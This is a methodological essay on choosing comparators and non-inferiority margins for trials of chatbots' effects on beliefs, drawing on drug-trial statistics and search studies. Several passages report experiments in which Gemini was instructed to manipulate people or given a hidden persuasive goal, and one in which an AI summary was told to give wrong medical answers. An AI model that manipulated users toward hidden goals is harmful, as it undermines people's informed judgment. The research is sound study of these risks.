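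These figures measure how much more a one-sided conversation with Gemini moved people than a set of one-sided cards did. That comparison is useful if the worry is that a propagandist will replace leaflets with a chatbot. It doesn't show how far Gemini moved people compared with balanced information or no information at all. If the cards persuaded people, as they were meant to, Gemini's total effect was larger than the odds ratios suggest. The 0.73 in the last row, for example, means that fewer people strengthened their belief after talking to Gemini than after reading the cards, not that Gemini put people off the supplement it was promoting.

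Differences in the strength of the cards also make it hard to compare domains. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. But when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, beliefs strengthened among 59% of the relevant health participants and only 49% of those in finance. The odds ratio was far higher in finance (4.76 against 1.04) because the finance cards strengthened so few people's beliefs.

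Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, whereas the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. Gemini may also have been less persuasive on health, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there. A group with no cards and no chatbot would have helped separate the two explanations.

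Slanted cards would be a poor comparator for a claim of safety, because a chatbot could manipulate people as much as the cards did and still pass a test of "no more manipulative than the cards".

### Official and expert material

An organisation that already has good material needs to know whether a chatbot would improve on it. The HPV trial suggests that a chatbot may not, but it does not show that the chatbot and the government material were equivalent. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the standard chatbot's effect minus the material's runs from about −0.22 to +0.12 standard deviations, so the chatbot could have been noticeably worse.

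The time participants spend with each source can affect the result. Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with that of an earlier US trial, in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. Their own trial required at least three minutes with either source, although parents still chose to spend about 70 seconds longer with the standard chatbot. If people would also spend longer with a chatbot in ordinary life, requiring equal times removes one of its real advantages.

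The content can also differ, unless researchers build the chatbot from the material it is compared with. Ash, Galletta and Opocher did this in *BallotBot*, a trial conducted before California's November 2024 election. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from the state's official voter guide. They randomly assigned 1,463 Californians to use either the chatbot or a digital version of the guide while answering five questions about a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Both groups had access to the same facts, so the trial tested the chatbot as a way of delivering them.

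On basic questions, whose answers were near the start of the guide, the BallotBot group scored 0.9 percentage points lower than the guide group. The standard error of 1.5 points gives a 95% interval of about −3.8 to +2.0, so BallotBot would have been equivalent to the guide with a margin of 5 points. On in-depth questions, whose answers were further in, the guide group got 76% right, and BallotBot raised this by 13.7 points. BallotBot also made people about seven seconds faster on each in-depth question, but over five seconds slower on each basic one.

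BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question, partly because they gave fewer wrong answers.

This result is more impressive than beating no information would be, because the guide is an official source with impartial analysis. But people had BallotBot or the guide open while they answered, so the quiz measured how well they could find facts, not what they knew or believed. When they took a similar quiz without help a week later, Ash and colleagues found no difference between the groups. The trial is also weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which can draw on far worse sources than a voter guide.

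### Human persuaders and advisers

A campaign that might replace its canvassers with AI needs a trial that compares the two. For a health service that might replace a telephone adviser, the comparison should be with advisers, who try to inform people rather than persuade them. In either case, the result depends on which canvassers or advisers the researchers recruit.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several kinds of persuader in their 2026 study, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on UK policy issues, AI moved attitudes by about 13 points compared with the placebo conversation. Its lead over human persuaders varied:

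| Human persuaders | Their effect against a placebo conversation | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The researchers compared the AI with debaters, including four world champions, as well as with ordinary online workers. Had they used only the workers, as some earlier studies did, readers could have objected that the humans were not trying or not very good. The debaters voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

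The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. This result would count as equivalence with a margin of 2 points.

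The slowed-down version is the better comparison for understanding why AI persuades people, because it holds speed and length constant. But it makes AI look weaker than it is to someone deciding whether to allow persuasive chatbots, since nobody would slow down a real product this way. The text-only format may also put canvassers at a disadvantage if they are used to persuading people by talking.

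When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

Even a finding that AI is no more persuasive than a human expert would not be very reassuring, because one chatbot can talk to far more people than any expert can. Whether people end up better informed also depends on whom the AI replaces. Some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

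### The same model with a different instruction

Researchers can measure the effect of one instruction by giving the same model two different prompts. This holds the model's knowledge, speed and interface constant, and it suits the regulator considering a rule about links to official advice. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared eight persuasion strategies and found that models told to provide facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

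Google DeepMind's two AI groups also differed only in their instructions. In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in people's beliefs or behaviour. On health, 55% of people changed sides when Gemini had the instruction to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only the hidden goal.

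Both versions of Gemini were set up to steer people, so the milder one was not a neutral chatbot. Nobody in these studies talked to Gemini as it would behave with an ordinary user. In a separate set of simulated conversations, 1.9% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed only to help someone decide, compared with 22.3% when it was given the hidden goal alone.

This kind of comparison also can't detect a fault that both versions share. If a chatbot gives out-of-date vaccine advice both with and without links to official sources, the two groups will be equally misinformed.

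### People's usual behaviour

A trial can also leave the comparison group free to search, ask a relative, use an app or do nothing. This gives the most direct estimate of what would change if people had the chatbot. This design deliberately holds very little constant, so researchers can't say which feature of the chatbot caused a difference.

People are often less thorough in everyday life than in a trial. In the Californian sample, 89% of people said they had received the voter guide, but only 54% of those usually or always read it. Participants were free to return to their source during the week after the first survey, but only 13% of the guide group did. BallotBot's advantage over a guide that people had to use may therefore differ from its advantage over what voters normally do.

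"Usual care" can also mean different things in different places. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that long waits for non-urgent treatment are currently normal in Britain, so a waiting list can be a realistic version of usual care there. Information habits similarly vary between countries and age groups, and they can change quickly.

Many people now use chatbots routinely, so comparing a chatbot with people's usual behaviour tends to shrink the measured difference. If a chatbot lowers quiz scores by 6 points compared with not using one, but 30% of the comparison group use a similar chatbot anyway, the gap between the groups falls to 4.2 points. In a large enough trial with a margin of δ = 5 points, the chatbot would pass. Whether this is a flaw depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A developer adding one more chatbot to a crowded market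 may want to know this difference, but it doesn't measure what chatbots are doing to public knowledge, which a ministry may want to know. Researchers should ask the comparison group what they used, whichever decision the trial informs.

### Matching the comparator to the decision

| Decision or question | Main comparator | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer a chatbot to people who would otherwise look nothing up | No contact | More people dropping out of the chatbot group |
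| Find out whether conversations about a topic change beliefs at all | Placebo conversation | A placebo topic that affects the outcome |
| Find out whether conversation adds anything to reading | Static text with the same content | Differences in length and time |
| Replace an official leaflet or guide | That leaflet or guide | Compulsory reading that few people would do in practice |
| Replace canvassers or advisers | The people who do the job now | Unskilled or poorly motivated humans |
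| Require or ban one feature of a chatbot | The same model without that feature | Faults that both versions share |
| Release a new general-purpose chatbot | Usual behaviour, or search as a simpler substitute | Chatbot use in the comparison group |

Most trials would benefit from a second comparator. The first should match the decision, and the second should show how much effect the first has by itself. The HPV trial included a no-message group, so it could show, without relying on the constancy assumption, that the chatbot and the government material both worked, at least for a while.

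A third comparator can show how much of an effect comes simply from taking part. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of medical trials that compared an active treatment, a placebo and no treatment. In those trials, between 25% and 45% of the improvement under treatment would have happened anyway. In a belief trial, the difference between a placebo conversation and no contact would show how much of the change comes from chatting to an AI, whatever the subject.

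A placebo group can be small. With 340 people in each main group, as in the earlier calculation for δ = 5, a placebo group of about 50 would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect if the leaflet raises scores by 10 points. The estimate of the effect's size would be rough, however, with an interval of about 6 points either side.

Using more comparators also gives researchers more chances to pick a flattering result. They should therefore name the main comparator, and the decision it is meant to inform, before collecting any data, and then report every comparison they made.

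## Internet search as the comparison

Search is the obvious comparator for most chatbot trials because many chatbot users would otherwise type the same question into a search engine. It is also very common. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) puts Google's traffic at 16 billion queries a day. Participants need no training, and researchers can give both groups the same question and time limit. Government agencies and social media companies recommend searching to check doubtful claims, so "no worse than search" sounds like a reasonable standard.

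Unlike a leaflet, search can give each person different information, depending on the words they type, the pages the engine ranks highly, the extracts it displays and the pages they open. If a chatbot matches search, it has matched the result of that whole process, including its mistakes.

### Searching to check false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five US experiments on whether searching online helps people judge news articles. In the first, the researchers showed 3,006 people three articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging them. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the truth. Encouragement to search raised the share of false or misleading articles that people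 rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%.

The other experiments varied the design:

| Study | Design | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Randomised, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As study 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
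| 4 | As study 2, but on Covid-19, within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Randomised, with compulsory Google searches, within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

Studies 2 to 4 had no group that judged the articles twice without searching, so some of the change may come from being asked again. Studies 1 and 5 were randomised, which avoids this problem, but their estimates are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for false articles runs from 0.3 to 11 points in study 1 and from 2 to 19 points in study 5. Still, all five studies found effects in the same direction.

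Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. The gap between belief in true and false articles widened by 1.5 points in study 1 and by about 4 in study 5. If the two were combined into a single score, search would look mildly helpful, even though it made people more likely to believe false articles. Researchers who include a search arm should therefore report belief in true and false claims separately.

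With δ at 5 points, a chatbot could raise belief in false stories by 10 points and still be non-inferior to a search arm in which belief rose by 5.7 points.

In study 5, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Of those who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one result from an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics that few reliable sources have written about. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned unreliable results, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". More generally, 77% of queries that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries.

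The rise in false belief was concentrated among people who got at least a tenth of their search results from unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed the false articles about as often as people who had not searched. This comparison isn't randomised, because people's queries partly determined which results they saw.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed the queries from study 5 and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they search. People who recognised a false article made more queries (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and reused less of the headline's wording. But someone who already doubts an article may phrase the query differently, so the wording could be a sign of doubt rather than the cause of a better answer. A simulation gives some support to the causal explanation, because the quality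 of the results varied with the part of the article that a language model used to write the queries.

Smaller studies have found effects in both directions. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), the share of students who correctly judged false news to be false fell from 96% to 80% after they searched. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Both studies measured the same people before and after searching, without a control group, and the students' scores had little room to rise. Together with the five US experiments, these studies suggest that searching can help or harm, depending on the claim and what is available to read about it.

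### Results that favour one side

Researchers can measure the influence of search results more directly by choosing which results people see. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 people whether each of ten medical treatments helps, doesn't help or has inconclusive evidence. For two treatments, participants answered without search results. For the others, they saw ten results, either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse.

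Participants correctly answered whether a treatment helps 43% of the time without search, 65% with mostly correct search results and 23% with mostly incorrect ones. If a chatbot's users scored 50% on the same questions, they would score 27 points above search users who saw mostly incorrect results, but 15 points below those who saw mostly correct ones. Real search results can be similarly one-sided. An earlier audit of a major search engine found that about 81% of the top ten results for such questions said the treatment helped.

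Other experiments have changed the order of search results. Epstein and Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with 1,137 Americans on the topics of artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. They excluded anyone with strong opinions on the topic. Participants spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google that contained 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages sorted from most to least favourable to one side, another saw the opposite order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

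The number of people who chose the favoured side rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the three experiments. These are relative increases, and the percentage-point increases are smaller. In the first experiment, 124 of the 246 people shown biased rankings chose the favoured side before searching and 155 did afterwards, a rise of about 13 percentage points. Epstein also led the original research, so this is not an independent replication, and the new data date from 2016.

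In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of search results affects attitudes when both sides are equally represented. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a page of ten results, five on each side, and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. About 70% of participants changed their attitude, but the amount of change did not differ detectably between rankings. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 8.6 times as likely if ranking had no effect as if it had one.

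The two sets of findings are compatible. The imitation Google showed six results to a page, so the first page of a biased ranking was entirely one-sided, whereas Draws and colleagues showed only one page, with results from both sides. Ranking may therefore influence people mainly by determining what they read. The exploratory analysis by Draws and colleagues also suggests that people tend to adopt the majority view among the results they examine. However, *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found that the amount of bias in the results did not affect how much people's attitudes changed when they made several queries on a debated topic.

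### AI summaries on the results page

Most of these experiments used a list of links, which is no longer what many people see when they search. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that often appear above the links, so participants in a search arm may now read a good deal of AI-generated text.

Estimates of how often Google's AI Overviews appear vary with the queries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed browsing data from 900 US adults for March 2025 and found an overview on about 18% of their Google searches. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent Google 11,000 questions that real users had asked and received an overview for 57.8% of them. The share ranged from 32% for travel questions to 84% for business questions.

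In many everyday searches, people are only looking for a particular website, and these searches rarely produce an AI summary. Aral and colleagues found AI answers on 12% of such searches in 2025 and on 60% of questions. People in a belief trial mostly have questions to answer, so they will see AI answers more often than the 18% reported for everyday searching.

Aral and colleagues also measured change over time by running the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, collecting 2.8 million results from 243 countries. Any change therefore came from Google rather than from its users. The share of queries with AI answers rose from 42% to 67% in the US, and the share for Covid queries rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. A trial on vaccine beliefs that used an identical protocol in both years could have had a list of links as its comparator in the first year and mostly AI answers in the second. The share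 also varied by country. Most countries with AI answers in 2025 had them on 55–70% of queries, but Iceland had them on 7% and France had none.

In the browsing data, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Chapekis and colleagues found that the drop in clicks remained after they adjusted for features of the query and each person's habits. But Google may show summaries for questions that people can settle quickly anyway, which could still explain some of the drop.

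In a randomised experiment, *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and let them search freely. Of the 88 people who had only links, 85% opened at least one result, compared with 64% of the 81 who also had an AI summary.

The researchers instructed the AI to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly. Correct answers fell from 65.9% with links alone to 43.2% with the AI summary, a difference of about 23 points (rough 95% interval 8 to 37). People who saw the summary were about as confident as those who didn't. A third group had the same summary and a chatbot that coached people in checking sources. This group got 52.2% right, which was not significantly different from either of the others.

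Summaries can also change attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about debated health issues, with either no AI summary or one that stressed benefits or harms. Summaries stressing benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those stressing harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Only the summaries stressing harms also had a clear effect on people's intentions and policy support. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar influence from "featured snippets", an older search feature that displays an extract from a web page as an answer. People tended to adopt whatever stance the snippet took.

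All these summaries and snippets were deliberately wrong or one-sided, so the experiments show how much a bad summary can influence people, but not how much an average one does. Aral and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. When the AI was right, people were about as accurate as those using traditional search, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much.

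The quality of the summaries therefore matters, and the 2.8 million results give some cause for concern. AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of query, even when the researchers paraphrased a sample of both to remove differences in style. AI answers also cited fewer sources that the site Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly credible and more that it rates as less credible. Hardly anyone clicks on the cited sources, so poor ones probably do most of their harm through what the summary repeats from them. A trial would still have to measure that harm, because an accurate summary can cite a poor source.

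AI summaries create a further problem when the same company makes the chatbot and the search engine. A Gemini model writes Google's AI overviews, so in a trial of Gemini against Google search, both groups may read text from closely related models. The comparison can then fail to detect any misconception that appears in both texts.

### The constancy assumption

A trial that compares a chatbot only with search measures N − C, where N is the average outcome with the chatbot and C with search. To estimate the chatbot's total effect, N − P, researchers have to add C − P, the benefit of search over a placebo conversation, from earlier studies. The constancy assumption is that this benefit is the same in the new trial as it was in the earlier ones:

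(C − P) now = (C − P) then

Suppose a 2023 vaccine study, done when search returned a list of links, found that searching raised quiz scores by 8 points compared with a placebo conversation. In a new trial, chatbot users score 2 points lower than people who search. Adding the two results gives an estimated gain of 6 points from the chatbot. But if search now raises scores by only 1 point because its summaries contain errors, the chatbot lowers them by 1. If better summaries have increased the benefit of search to 12 points, the chatbot raises scores by 10. The new trial would find the same 2-point deficit in all three cases.

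The assumption is about the difference between the average scores of the search and placebo groups, so it can fail even if the search engine never changes. Once most people have learned the main facts about a vaccine from the news, the placebo group will score higher and searching will raise scores by less. The assumption can still hold if both averages change by the same amount.

Medicine has enough old trials to check whether such effects stay the same in later ones. Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, examined 236 meta-analyses, which pool the results of similar trials and here covered 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. In 58.5% of the meta-analyses, the treatment's advantage over placebo tended to be smaller in later trials, compared with about 50% expected if there were no general trend. Placebo groups may account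 for much of the decline, since their results tended to improve over time in 58.6% of cases, while results under active treatment showed no clear trend.

The advantage tended to shrink in 58.5% of the meta-analyses and grow in 41.5%. Half of the meta-analyses had seven trials or fewer, so an apparent trend in either direction can easily arise by chance, and the 58.5% figure doesn't mean that constancy failed in that many cases. The average correlation between year and effect was weak, at −0.083, although its 95% interval of −0.138 to −0.028 excludes zero. Duro and colleagues also tried to predict the latest trial's effect from the earlier ones and concluded that it was typically about 12% smaller. This estimate is uncertain, because its interval just includes no shrinkage.

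An effect can also seem to fade because the first estimate was too high. Duro and colleagues cite a calculation for pairs of trials in which researchers run the second only if the first finds a significant effect. If the first trial has 80% power, it will overstate the effect by about 11% on average relative to the second, because overestimates are more likely to be significant. Journals can inflate estimates in belief research in the same way if they prefer striking findings about search.

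A search engine's results page can change between trials, unlike a drug's chemical composition. The jump in AI answers about Covid from 1% to 66% took about a year. There is some evidence that the effect of searching is stable over shorter periods. When Aslett and colleagues had new participants search for the same false articles three to six months after publication, the effect was 6.6 points, compared with 7.1 in the first 48 hours. But those searches took place before AI Overviews existed, so searching may now add more or less than 6 or 7 points to belief in false news, or even reduce it.

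The most reliable solution is to measure C − P again by including a placebo conversation in the new trial. If that is impossible, researchers should use the most recent estimate from the same country and type of results page, and show how the conclusion would change if search's benefit had since halved or disappeared.

### Specifying a search arm

A report that says only "participants used internet search" doesn't tell readers what the comparator was. It should at least give:

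- the search engine, the country and language, the type of device, and the dates of the searches
- whether AI summaries were available, and what share of participants saw one
- whether participants had to search or could choose to, for how long, and whether they could open a chatbot from the results page
- whether participants saw the test questions before they searched.

A participant who has just read the test statement "The vaccine alters human DNA" may paste it into the search box, as some of the Americans in study 5 did with headlines. The trial would then measure how search responds to the researchers' wording. Giving participants a general task first, such as finding out whether the vaccine is safe, lets them choose their own words. Researchers who want a baseline measurement must show the test statements first, but they can give the baseline questions to only a random subset of participants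 to see whether the questions affect what people search for.

Researchers should also record what appeared on the screen, including the text of any AI summary. A list of visited pages isn't enough, because more than a third of participants in Bink and colleagues' 2026 experiment opened no results at all. Researchers also can't reliably reconstruct the results later. Chapekis and colleagues waited until 10 and 11 April to collect the results pages for searches made in March, and Google may have added or removed some of the summaries by then. A browser extension can save each page as it loads, with the participant's consent, but some data will be missing. In study 5, the extension recorded only 73% of the search group's evaluations of false articles.

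The last choice is whether to allow AI summaries. For a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot, the right main comparator is an arm that leaves summaries on wherever the search engine would normally show them, because that is what people would use instead. An arm without summaries allows a comparison between the chatbot and a list of links, and makes the result easier to relate to older studies. Including both arms also makes it possible to measure the summaries' effect on beliefs. About 340 people in each arm would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the size Xu and colleagues found for one-sided summaries. Ordinary summaries may well have smaller effects, which would take more people to detect.

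Researchers can build their own results page, as Bink and colleagues did with links from the Brave search engine and summaries from a Gemini model. They can then turn the summaries on or off without changing the rest of the page, but this page may differ from the one people use at home. They can also use a live search engine and hide the summaries in one arm with a browser extension. This is more realistic, but the engine may change during the trial. Recruiting for all arms over the same days ensures that any change affects them all.

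The main analysis should include everyone assigned to the arm with summaries, whether or not a summary appeared. People who type full questions are more likely to get a summary than people who type a few keywords, and the two groups may also differ in what they already know.

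## Setting the margin

Suppose search raises scores on the vaccine quiz by 4 points and the researchers set δ at 5. People using a chatbot that teaches them nothing would score 4 points lower than people using search. That difference is within the margin, so a large enough trial would find the chatbot non-inferior. Drug regulators prevent this by basing the margin on the comparator's known effect.

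### M1 and M2

The FDA uses two limits to set the margin. M1 is the comparator's whole benefit over placebo, or as much of it as earlier trials have reliably established. M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept. M2 usually serves as the margin, and it cannot exceed M1, because a new drug that is worse than the comparator by more than M1 may be no better than placebo.

The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots behind heart attacks. Pooled placebo-controlled trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval whose lower end was 2.1. M1 was set at that lower end to be cautious. Any new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial then ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, and the FDA approved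 reteplase.

M1 comes from data, and the FDA wants a trial to rule out any loss larger than M1 with a high degree of certainty. M2 is a judgement, so the agency may tolerate a confidence interval that extends slightly beyond M2, as long as it ends well short of M1. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but the final version contained no new definition.

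In the vaccine trial, suppose earlier studies found that search raises quiz scores by 10 points compared with a placebo conversation, with a 95% interval from 6 to 14. M1 is then 6, and requiring the chatbot to keep half of the benefit gives a margin of 3. Suppose public health advisers also decide that a loss of more than 2 points would do noticeable harm. The researchers should set δ at 2, the strictest of these figures. If the advisers had been willing to accept a loss of 8 points, M1 would still have capped δ at 6.

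Advisers still need to judge whether a margin is acceptable when it follows the rule of keeping half the comparator's effect. The EMA does not accept a share of that effect as a clinical justification unless researchers also consider what losing that share would mean for patients. If search raised scores by 40 points, a chatbot could raise them by almost 20 points less and still meet the rule.

M1 also depends on which earlier studies researchers include. The FDA expects them to use all the relevant ones, since leaving out a study that found no effect would inflate M1. When only one earlier trial exists, the agency suggests that a 99% interval may be safer. In the vaccine example, this would lower M1 from 6 to about 4.7. If some large trials found little or no effect, a non-inferiority trial may be the wrong design. Search has this problem, because it has made people more accurate in some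 studies and less accurate in others.

### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

Researchers have two main ways to combine the earlier evidence with the new trial. Let h be the earlier estimate of C − P, the benefit of search over a placebo conversation, and let SE_H be its standard error. Let d̂ be the new trial's estimate of N − C, the chatbot's score minus the search score, and let SE_N be its standard error.

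The fixed-margin method takes two steps. Researchers first calculate M1 as the lower limit of the earlier 95% interval:

M1 = h − 1.96 × SE_H

They then check that the new trial's 95% interval lies above −M1:

d̂ − 1.96 × SE_N > −M1

Because it uses two 95% intervals, statisticians also call this the 95-95 method. Putting the first formula into the second gives

d̂ + h > 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N)

The left-hand side is the estimated benefit of the chatbot over a placebo conversation. The synthesis method uses the same estimate but calculates its uncertainty in one step, using the usual formula for the sum of two independent estimates:

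d̂ + h > 1.96 × √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

The fixed-margin method is always harder to pass, because the sum of two positive numbers is greater than the square root of the sum of their squares.

Either method can also require the chatbot to keep a share f of search's benefit. The requirement N − P > f × (C − P) can be rearranged as

(N − C) + (1 − f) × (C − P) > 0

Under the fixed-margin method, δ becomes (1 − f) × M1. Under the synthesis method, the chatbot passes if

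d̂ + (1 − f) × h > 1.96 × √(SE_N² + (1 − f)² × SE_H²)

The choice of method can decide the result. With 340 people in each group, a standard deviation of 20 and a requirement to keep half the benefit, the fixed-margin method gives a margin of 3 points, and the chatbot passes only if it scores at least as high as search. Under the synthesis method, it can pass with a score up to 1.4 points lower than search.

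Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, work through a real case involving docetaxel, a lung cancer drug that had beaten placebo in an earlier trial. The hazard (the rate at which patients died) was 1.78 times as high on placebo as on docetaxel (95% interval 1.14 to 2.86). Researchers later compared a newer drug, pemetrexed, with docetaxel in a trial designed to run until 400 events had occurred.

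The hazard ratio here is the hazard on docetaxel divided by the hazard on pemetrexed, so a ratio above 1 favours pemetrexed. The cautious estimate of docetaxel's benefit is 1.14, and 1/1.14 gives a margin of 0.88. To keep half the benefit, researchers halve it on the logarithmic scale by taking the square root of 0.88, which gives a margin of 0.94.

| Rule | Margin | Observed ratio pemetrexed needs |
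| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed margin, any benefit over placebo | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Fixed margin, keep half of docetaxel's benefit | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Synthesis, keep half of docetaxel's benefit | 0.83 | 1.01 |

To pass the fixed-margin test for keeping half of docetaxel's benefit, pemetrexed would have to look clearly better than docetaxel, with patients on docetaxel dying at a 14% higher rate. The requirement is this strict because the earlier trial's estimate of docetaxel's benefit was imprecise. Belief researchers who estimate search's benefit from one small study will have the same difficulty.

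The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug has any effect. With this method, people can debate the margin separately from the new trial's results, and its extra strictness leaves some allowance for a comparator that is slightly less effective than it was. The FDA also accepts the synthesis method for showing that a drug keeps enough of the comparator's benefit, if researchers justify the constancy assumption. EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the drug industry, commented on the 2010 draft that M1 was "simply a nuisance parameter" that added confusion, and that the two methods differ only in how they pool the variances.

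A fixed margin has an advantage for belief trials because researchers can state it in points before the trial begins. The EMA notes that under the synthesis method they can set in advance only the share of the benefit to be kept. In the vaccine example, keeping half the benefit under that method amounts to a margin of 4.4 points with 340 people per group and 3.9 points with 2,100. Public health advisers can't easily judge whether a margin is tolerable if it changes with the size of the trial.

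A trial with its own placebo group can test directly whether the chatbot is better than a placebo conversation, so it doesn't need M1 for that purpose. It still needs M2 to decide how much worse than search the chatbot can be and still be acceptable.

### Differences or ratios

A margin can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice matters when the baseline changes. Suppose 80% of people believe a rumour after a placebo conversation and 60% believe it after searching. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.75. A few years later the rumour has faded, and the figures are 20% and 15%. The ratio is still 0.75, but the difference is now 5 points. A 20-point margin taken from the earlier study would be four times the whole benefit of searching.

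The FDA faced this problem with heart attack drugs. Death rates in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials had been falling, so the agency used ratios for later drugs of this kind. Tenecteplase was compared with alteplase, which reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 of the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gave a margin of 1.14 times the risk on alteplase. The trial's upper limit was 1.104, and the drug reached the market.

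A ratio hides the baseline, however, so researchers who use one as a margin should also state the difference it would allow.

### The cost of a small margin

The earlier formula for the number of people needed in each group has the general form

n = 2σ² × (z_α + z_β)² / (δ + d)²

where σ is the standard deviation and d the true difference. With σ = 20, a one-sided α of 0.025 (z_α = 1.96) and 90% power (z_β = 1.28), it gives these numbers:

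| δ | People per group if the two are truly equal | People per group if the chatbot is truly 1 point worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,100 | 8,400 |
| 3 | 930 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 340 | 525 |

The advisers' margin of 2 points therefore requires about six times as many people as a margin of 5 points, and far more than that if the chatbot is slightly worse than search.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring participants' knowledge beforehand and adjusting for it. If the first score explains 45% of the variation in the final score, they need 45% fewer people, or about 1,150 per group for δ = 2.

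If 1,150 is still too many, researchers should not widen the margin just to make the trial affordable. The EMA calls doing so bad practice and says they should admit that they can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard. A team that can afford only 340 people per group can still run the trial and publish the interval, but it should not call a 5-point loss negligible because it couldn't afford a trial that would rule out a smaller loss.

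### When there is no benefit to preserve

M1 makes sense only if the comparator has a benefit. Neither direction on an attitude scale is inherently better, so search has no benefit there for a chatbot to preserve. If searching moves people 3 points towards supporting a carbon tax, half of that movement is no basis for a margin. M1 also doesn't make sense when the comparator is a placebo conversation, which is supposed to have no effect, or when searching makes people less accurate. In all these cases, δ has to come from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. The EMA does this for drug safety, basing the margin on something like an acceptable increase in risk.

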